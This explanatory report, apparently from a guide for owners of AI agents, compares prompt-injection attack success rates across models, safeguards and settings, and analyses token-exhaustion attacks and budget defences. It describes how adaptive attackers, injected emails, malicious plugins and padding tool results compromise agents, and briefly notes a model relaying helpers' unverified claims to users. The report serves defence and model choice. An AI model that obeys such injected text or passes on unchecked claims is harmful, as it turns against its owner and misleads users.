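| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 1.0% for that model, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

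Anthropic has an interest in these tables, but the testing conditions don't seem to favour it. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against injection and the others through their ordinary public services, which may have had safeguards of their own. A more serious concern is that the scores may not hold against new kinds of attack. Gray Swan gave developers in the March competition the attacks that had worked on their own models. If it still does, later models may have learned to resist those attacks and similar ones without becoming much harder to fool in a new way.

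The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model hadn't changed. The later test had more attacks and included the effect of a safety feature that sometimes passes a request to an older model. A success rate applies to one version of a model on one version of a test, so small differences between rates from different months mean very little.

Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new system card, which again has a section on prompt injection. A new version can be much better or somewhat worse at resisting injection than the one it replaces, so figures for the exact version are the most useful when choosing between current models, such as Opus 5.5 or those in OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 families.

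### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker can usually send more than one email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in the July test. The formula gives 3.0% for 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Measured rates were below the formula's for other models too, as this table of figures from Anthropic's July and September cards shows.

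| Model and test | One attempt | 15 attempts by the formula | 15 attempts as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Rounding explains some of this, but not all of it. Fable 5.1's "0.1%" was five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and starting from 0.07%, the formula gives the measured 1.0%. But even if Opus 5's true July rate was 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

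The rest of the gap probably arises because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are far easier to attack than others, and after several failures, the scenario is more likely to be a hard one. Suppose, for example, that each attempt has a 6% chance of success in one scenario out of 30 and no chance in the other 29. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 60% chance of having succeeded in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, for an average of 2.0%. Gray Swan measured these same two averages for Opus 5, although many other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would also fit them.

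According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, another Gray Swan test found that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the gap between the predicted and measured rates widened with more attempts.

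This is mildly reassuring for the owner of one email assistant, since a persistent attacker may keep failing, but it doesn't help owners as a group. If somebody sends one email to 1,000 assistants with an average 0.2% chance of obeying it, two will obey on average, however the risk is spread among them. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, 31 would obey.

The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker revised its emails after each response and raised its success rate from under 1% to 96.7%. The formula greatly underestimates the risk from an attacker like that.

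### One model in different settings

A single figure for a model's injection risk can mislead, because the risk varies with the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports from Claude Opus 4.6's February 2026 system card that no attack succeeded when the model worked as a coding agent, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

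The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of screen control use 14 scenarios. If this test did too, the figures are the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Three scenarios would then have withstood 200 attempts by an attacker who succeeded about once in six attempts on average.

VentureBeat describes this as moving the same attack from one setting to another. In Anthropic's later cards, though, coding and screen control have separate sets of scenarios, and the automated attacker trains on each set, so some of the difference may come from one test being harder than the other. Even so, an owner who had read only the coding result would not have known the risk of letting the same model operate a browser.

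The most dangerous setting varies by model and test. In the March competition, agents that called tools, as an email assistant does, had the highest attack success rate at 4.82%, followed by screen control at 3.13% and coding at 2.51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was much more vulnerable when controlling a screen (16.2%) than when calling tools (8.9%). In the September benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of screen-control cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the tool-calling cases.

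The risk also depends on whether a model's reasoning is on. In Anthropic's September screen-control test, Opus 5 followed 0.18% of attacks with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. The July card showed no such difference because runs that used reasoning were mislabelled as having none. But in the July browser test, Opus 4.8 followed more attacks with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

### When the attacker has practised

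The benchmark figures come from fixed attacks. An adaptive attack, which is revised against a particular model or defence, is a much harder test. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and co-authors, *The Attacker Moves Second*, for the finding that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero.

Anthropic's system cards report tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. For coding, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and Anthropic's injection scanner off. The browser column comes from a different test, which used attacks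 that testers had written against Opus 4.7.

| Model | Coding, earlier attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Screen control | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

No model did best in all four columns. Sonnet 5 did best in three, even though Anthropic sells it as a smaller and less capable model than Opus 5, but it was among the worst at screen control.

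Changing the attacker made more difference than changing the model. When Gray Swan improved Shade, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold, from 2.68% to 90.93%. Among the four models facing the stronger Shade, the highest rate was less than five times the lowest. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that "Opus 5 is very hard to prompt inject successfully" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The July tests supported that claim, but within two months a better attacker had beaten the model in all 40 coding scenarios.

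Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive. Shade was tested on the same scenarios it had trained on, while a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks being noticed after a few dozen failures. However, Shade's coding attacks were trained on older models and run unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better.

The scanner cut Opus 5's rate against the stronger attacker from 90.93% to 18.21% and Fable 5.1's from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Sonnet 5's only from 19.47% to 15.76%. With the scanner on, the four models ranged from 12.80% to 34.09%, and Sonnet 5 no longer had the lowest rate. A model that looks best on its own may not be the best with safeguards in place, and the owner of a commercial agent normally gets the model and its safeguards together.

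### When a different model answers

Fable 5.1's 9.26% comes from attacks on requests that an older model answered in its place. Anthropic's most capable models have safety filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when a filter flags a request, an older model can answer instead. Attacks on coding agents often look like cybersecurity work. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and about 9.8% of the attacks in those requests succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks in them succeeded.

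The stronger attacker produced the same split. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, so nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached it worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled led to a successful attack.

The filter sent the requests that looked most like hacking to the substitute, Opus 4.8, and those may well have been the more dangerous attacks. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 is practically immune or that Opus 4.8 is the whole problem. The only way to find out how well Fable 5.1 resists these attacks would be to run all of them on it with the filter off.

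Substituting Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1 doesn't always raise the risk of injection. On the fixed benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Injections succeeded about as rarely against Opus 4.8 (one of 1,653 runs) as against Fable 5.1 (four of 5,471). Shade had trained on earlier Claude models, which would make an older substitute easier for it to attack.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 works in a similar way. Most Claude applications send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5, while developers who build their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. An owner who pays for the newest model may therefore get an older one during an attack, so a filter meant to stop users from misusing the model can make the agent more vulnerable to outsiders.

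### Separating the model from the reviewer

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attacks on the model had failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. That result was for Opus 5 with auto mode, which adds a scanner and a reviewer. Without them, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A test has to vary the model and the safeguards separately to show how much protection comes from the model.

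Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. Anthropic reported the success rates in August.

| Agent's model | Without a reviewer | With the product's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
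| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

OpenAI's reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching to a Claude model with no reviewer would have stopped more than 99% of them. On this test, the choice of model mattered more than having a reviewer.

The test can't show whether Anthropic's reviewer added any protection. The 0.09% average across three models, with 720 attempts each, amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be chance. The earlier results on dangerous commands and overreach are better evidence for the reviewer.

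Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. This could have hurt the Claude models, since an attack built for one model often works on its relatives, or helped them, if Anthropic had trained the newer models to resist whatever had beaten Opus 4.7. High rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are roughly what one would expect, because attacks that beat a resistant model in the March competition worked well on nearly everything else. An attacker who tuned attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably do better against it than 19.03%, and nobody tuned attacks on the three Claude models either.

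There are other reasons for caution. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out safeguards in the developers' own browser extensions, and OpenAI's model did worst on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was also well behind Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 20.0% to 2.0%. Two companies using different attacks found a large gap in the same direction, so the gap is unlikely to come only from how one of them set up its test.

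### What no successes in 6,000 attempts can prove

In one open challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on a Claude model, trying to make it leak confidential information. It leaked nothing, but the attackers still did some damage because processing the emails cost about $500, or roughly eight cents each.

If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. If none of 6,000 attempts succeeded, one can therefore be fairly confident that the true success rate was no higher than about 3/6,000, or 0.05%.

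But this rate applies only to the emails that people happened to send. Many were probably copies of familiar tricks, and an owner learns little more from 1,000 copies of a trick the model recognises than from one. If skilled attackers wrote only 60 of the emails, the same rule allows them a success rate of up to 5%. An agent that reads one obvious attack after another may also be more likely to treat a message as hostile than it would be in an ordinary inbox, where most messages are harmless.

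The emails seem to have been weak on the whole, since 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes at the 0.5% rate that competition participants achieved against Opus 4.5. Those participants could see the agent's whole conversation, knew which tool call they needed and got an immediate response. Somebody writing to a stranger's assistant normally has none of these advantages. The challenge is therefore decent evidence that a well-defended model will stop casual attackers, who make up a good deal of what an ordinary owner is likely to face.

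It can't show that nobody will succeed, and one person with more patience reported success against newer models from the same family. In July 2026, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) described getting Fable 5 to run untrusted code when the user had asked only for a summary of a small code project. In ten runs of the attack, the agent looked more closely and refused in two, and safety filters stepped in during four. Opus 4.8 ran the code more reliably, and the researcher judged Fable 5 probably more robust.

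The results don't contradict each other, because one test used a coding agent that could run programs, while the challenge used an email assistant guarding information. The number of failed attempts matters less once somebody has found an attack that works, because others can then copy it.

### What a resistant model leaves open

All these tests concern text that the agent reads while doing a task. OpenClaw can also load plugins, which add new abilities to the agent. In SafeClawArena, a test of agents of this kind, malicious plugins succeeded with every model. The agent has good reason to treat a plugin as legitimate because its owner installed it. A plugin may also contain ordinary program code, which does whatever its author wrote, however well the model resists malicious instructions. Switching models therefore won't help much against malicious plugins, and owners need to be careful about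 what they install.

Many agents use an expensive model to direct the work and cheaper ones for routine reading, such as summarising web pages or sorting an inbox. The cheaper models therefore read the text that strangers wrote. In the July benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna 43.9% of the time, more than twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. An owner who chose Sol for its resistance to injection would lose much of the benefit if the agent used Luna to read incoming email.

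Even a helper without tools can mislead the main model, for instance by reporting that the head of department has approved a refund, and the main model might not check. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of part of the Opus 5 card, and the review noted preliminary signs that Opus 5 could pass on its helpers' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and planned to study arrangements in which a model works with helpers.

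Sonnet 5's results in coding and browsing show that a cheaper helper model isn't always more vulnerable to injection. For the email assistant, the most relevant figure is the attack success rate against whichever model opens the supplier's message, measured in a test where the agent calls tools, since that is closest to what the assistant does.

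## What limits token exhaustion: budgets, approvals and model choice

A model that resists injected instructions can still run up a large bill, because a tool may return far too much text, even if the text contains no malicious instructions. Requiring approval for each action doesn't help much. Suppose the printing supplier's website splits its price list into hundreds of pages, and the email assistant opens one after another. Each request looks harmless, costs very little, and doesn't show the owner the running total. Most owners would also have let the assistant open pages without asking, since reading changes nothing.

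An owner who had to approve every page would probably notice something odd by the fortieth. But they would also have to approve every page on ordinary days, which leads many people to turn approval requests off.

### Asking when the total gets high

A more suitable gate adds up the cost of the session and requires the owner's approval when the total passes a set amount, because the harm comes from the total.

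Choosing the amount is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 24 legitimate jobs a fixed limit of ten cents, and only 13 finished. The limit interrupted nine of the others, each after the agent had passed nine of its ten milestones. The researchers also tried a limit that rose to 13 and then 16 cents once the software itself had verified progress. With that limit, 22 jobs finished and none were interrupted by it. The average cost per session rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents, but the cost per finished job fell from about 18 cents to about 12.

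A plain 16-cent limit might have done just as well, so this doesn't show that checking progress helps. The software also raised the limit without asking anyone. There seem to be no published experiments in which people approve or refuse further spending. Requests to spend more would be much rarer than requests to approve single actions, which should reduce approval fatigue. But an owner who sees that a job is nearly finished will usually pay for the rest.

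Waiting for the owner can cost money. Anthropic doesn't charge for running time while its hosted agents wait for an answer, but the cached copy of the conversation may expire during the wait. Storing a 100,000-token conversation again on Fable 5.2 costs $1.00, while reading it from the cache costs two cents. For a session of that size, a ten-cent approval threshold could cost more than it saves.

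### What each limit catches

A developer can limit a single request to the model, a session, a whole task or everything on the account.

| Limit | Excess it catches | Excess it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Per request | A huge tool result or a very long answer | Many requests of ordinary size |
| Per session | Steady growth and long chains of tool calls | Work spread over several sessions |
| Per task | The same, plus retries and helper agents | Many separate tasks of ordinary size |
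| Per account | Any excess, once the total is large enough | Excess too small to reach the total |

For single requests, Anthropic lets developers cap how much text the agent takes from a web page. A cap on output is less dependable. Khan (2026) warns in *Token Budgets* that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, although the limit in Zhou and colleagues' tests covered both hidden reasoning and visible output.

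Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from public bug reports about 21 software frameworks. Because these are only the reported cases, we can't tell from them how common overruns are. Many existing tools check the cost only after a call, when the owner already owes the money. A safer method is to reserve the most a call could cost before sending it, then release whatever wasn't spent. But if the estimate is too high, the software will refuse calls the owner could afford. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost.

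Helper agents that run at the same time can exceed a shared spending limit. Two helpers may each check the balance, find enough money for one call, and make that call. Software with this flaw exceeded its limit in all 30 of Khan's test runs, while three correctly written versions never did. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's specialised program.

Several limits together work better than one. Zhang and colleagues' check on sudden growth usually stopped an attack at the second or third request. When they removed it, the other limits still stopped every kind of attack, but five of the six kinds caused 4.2 to 14.7 times as much excess usage before they were stopped. Attacks designed to grow slowly triggered the limits on calls or cost instead.

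In the open challenge where people sent an assistant 6,000 emails, each email cost about eight cents to process. A sensible limit per task would allow that, so only a limit on the whole account would have helped. A $100 account limit would have stopped the spending after about 1,200 emails, but it would also have stopped the assistant.

Any hard limit caps the bill but lets an attacker who can use up the budget stop the service. Smaller limits inside the account limit make that harder. Zhang and colleagues' most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, so about 30 like it would use up a $100 monthly budget. If the software stopped each session at ten cents, it would take about 1,000. An owner could also set aside a separate budget for mail from strangers, so that a flood of it wouldn't stop the owner's own work.

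### Budgets that an agent can't renew

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combine several of these limits in a defence for businesses whose agents do well-defined jobs, such as changing an airline booking. They assume an attacker can alter documents, tool results and error messages, but not the software that runs the agent. The defence's guarantees hold only if token counts are accurate, output limits are enforced and business records are trustworthy.

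Before the job starts, the software divides it into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within each subtask but can't add more. When the agent finishes a subtask, the software checks the business's own records, for example to see whether the booking has changed. It then opens the next subtask and passes on a short list of facts instead of the whole conversation, so padding from earlier results doesn't carry over.

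Each subtask gets one token budget, *B*:

*B* = 1.02 × max(*Y*, *q*)

Here *Y* is an estimate of what a subtask needs, set high enough to cover nearly all the attack-free runs used to calculate it, and *q* is the most that the subtask's first request could use. The factor of 1.02 adds a 2% margin. Retrying or restarting the subtask doesn't give it a new budget.

Before every model call, the software counts the input tokens, adds the maximum possible output and reserves the sum. After the call, it records the actual use and releases the rest. No call can use more than its reservation, and the software never reserves more than is left under the job's token cap, so the total can't exceed the cap. Each job is also limited to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

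The software stops the agent if a subtask runs out of tokens or the agent keeps repeating itself without progress. The agent may resume from the last verified point, using a reserve of 10% of the job's token cap. All subtasks share this reserve, and a job gets at most three attempts to resume.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 127 jobs, most of them in customer service. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the new controls. The table shows average results for Qwen at the highest strength of each attack.

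| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Change in jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

Without an attack, both agents used about 180,000 tokens per job and completed 76% of their jobs. The defence kept token use within about 18% of that level under all three attacks. It cut token use by 77% in the attack with the very large result, but by only 5% in the attack with false errors, which had added few tokens even without the defence. The reductions with DeepSeek were similar, at about 74% and 8%.

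The defence had little effect on normal jobs. DeepSeek completed 86% of them with it and 83% without it, and average token use changed by less than 2% for either model. Results varied more within individual job types. With the defence, for example, Qwen used 9% more tokens on telecom jobs, and its completion rate on retail jobs was 5 percentage points lower, a difference of about two jobs out of 39.

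Qwen needed the reserve to complete most jobs. Across all attack strengths, it completed 55% to 64% of jobs with the reserve, depending on the kind of attack, and only 21% to 31% without it. One-time budgets alone would mostly have replaced wasted tokens with unfinished jobs.

A much simpler defence might have achieved a good part of the largest saving. The comparison agent had no token budget, and the experiments didn't include a plain cap on the size of tool results by itself. The attacks were also mild, with at most four interventions per job, whereas loops in earlier studies ran to hundreds of calls. The cap should hold against those too, but nobody knows how many jobs would still finish.

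The method also needs jobs with known steps and records to check, such as changing a booking. It doesn't work well for finding a cheaper printing supplier, because no database records whether the search was good enough.

### Three models under the same attack

Budgets limit the damage with any model, but the model affects how quickly an attack uses up the budget. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious add-on in a realistic OpenClaw system and paid real provider bills. The add-on put the agent through needless steps before it returned an answer. Across three attack strengths, the models took in 2.7 to 16.4 times as much input as for an ordinary request.

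Gemini 2.5 Pro began by doing the repetitive work itself, then wrote a small program to do it. Its input rose with the strength of the attack, from 4.3 to 16.4 times normal. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a program early on, and its input stayed just under three times normal at every strength. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used many tokens on trial and error. At the highest strength, its session grew so long that the software had to compact it, and the agent never returned the right answer.

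| Model | Ordinary request | Most expensive attacked request | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 cents | 28.6 cents | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.7 cents | $1.01 | 5.4 times |

The amplification factor is a poor predictor of what an attack costs. Gemini had by far the largest factor, partly because its ordinary requests were short, but Claude cost more than three times as much as Gemini under attack. DeepSeek cost far less under attack than Claude did on an ordinary request.

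Dong and colleagues calculated these costs at July 2026 list prices without cache discounts, so the real bills were lower. More than 90% of the input in the strongest attacks came from the cache. With Anthropic's usual discount, the $1.01 cost for Claude would fall to a little over 20 cents. The study covers only one kind of attack on one agent system, and newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

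Writing a program saved tokens because the model no longer had to produce the repetitive text itself. But the model still had to reread the conversation at each extra step, so even DeepSeek used nearly three times its normal input.

### When a dearer model costs less

Suppose a cheap model uses ten times its normal tokens under attack, and a more expensive one uses only twice its normal tokens. In OpenAI's current price list, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as Sol, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same as Astra.

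A task that takes 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 25 cents on Sol and $1.00 on Astra, before any cache discount. Under attack it costs $2.50 on Sol and $2.00 on Astra, so the dearer model is now cheaper. But the owner pays for ordinary tasks too. If a share *a* of tasks come under attack, the average costs are:

- **Sol:** $0.25 × (1 + 9*a*)
- **Astra:** $1.00 × (1 + *a*)

The two models cost the same when *a* is 0.6, so Astra saves money only if attackers reach more than 60% of the owner's tasks, which would be unusual. Caching wouldn't change this, because Astra's cache prices are also four times Sol's.

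With a bigger price gap, the more expensive model always costs more. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, so the same task costs about one cent normally and 12.5 cents under attack, which is still an eighth of what it costs on Astra with no attack. If attacks multiply the cheaper model's cost by ten and the more expensive model's by two, a model that costs at least five times as much per token can't save money even if every task is under attack.

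The more expensive model may still be worth its price for better work or more resistance to injection, for example, but it rarely lowers the bill under attack. The factors here are invented, and no one seems to have published tests of the same token attack on a developer's current cheap and expensive models. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the cheapest model also had the smallest increase.

Some cheap models charge more per token beyond a certain length. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that the model matches Luna's price up to 100,000 tokens but costs five times as much beyond that. Luna's price rises only at 272,000 tokens, when the input price doubles and the output price rises by half. An attack that lengthens a Haiku session past 100,000 tokens therefore raises both the number of tokens and the price of each. A limit of 100,000 tokens per request would prevent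 the price increase.

Prices also change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reports that Anthropic halved the price of reading Sonnet 5.5's cache, to $0.10 per million tokens. An owner who sets a limit in dollars should check it after a price cut, because the same limit then allows more tokens.

### Reasoning effort and automatic routing

Many models let the developer choose how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five settings, from low to max. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 for the same drawing at different settings. The drawing cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds at low, compared with 3.4 cents and just over five minutes at max. This is one prompt on one model, but the setting alone raised the cost 36-fold, which is more than the increases in many of the attack studies.

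A lower reasoning effort setting should limit attacks that prolong hidden reasoning, and Khan recommends such controls where an output limit doesn't cover reasoning. It probably does less against long chains of tool calls, since Lee and colleagues found that shortening a model's reasoning didn't reliably stop these loops. Lowering effort may also affect prompt injection, since turning reasoning off raised the attack success rate in one of Anthropic's tests and lowered it in another. Neither test compared low effort with high effort, so the best setting for an agent that reads strangers' text is still unclear.

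Some systems choose the model automatically, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. This lowers the average price, but the maximum cost of an attack depends on the most expensive model available. If Sol handles 90% of the example tasks and Astra the other 10%, the average task costs 32.5 cents. A task that uses ten times the normal tokens, all of them on Astra, costs $10, about 31 times the average. There seem to be no published measurements of whether an attack can cause a system to choose the more expensive model.

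Switching models during a session can also waste money, because one model normally can't use another's cached conversation. When a 100,000-token conversation moves to Astra, storing it in Astra's cache costs $1.00, whereas reading it would cost four cents if it were already there.

An owner whose agent uses several models should set spending limits in dollars. A token limit that allows $1 of input on Sol would allow $4 on Astra.
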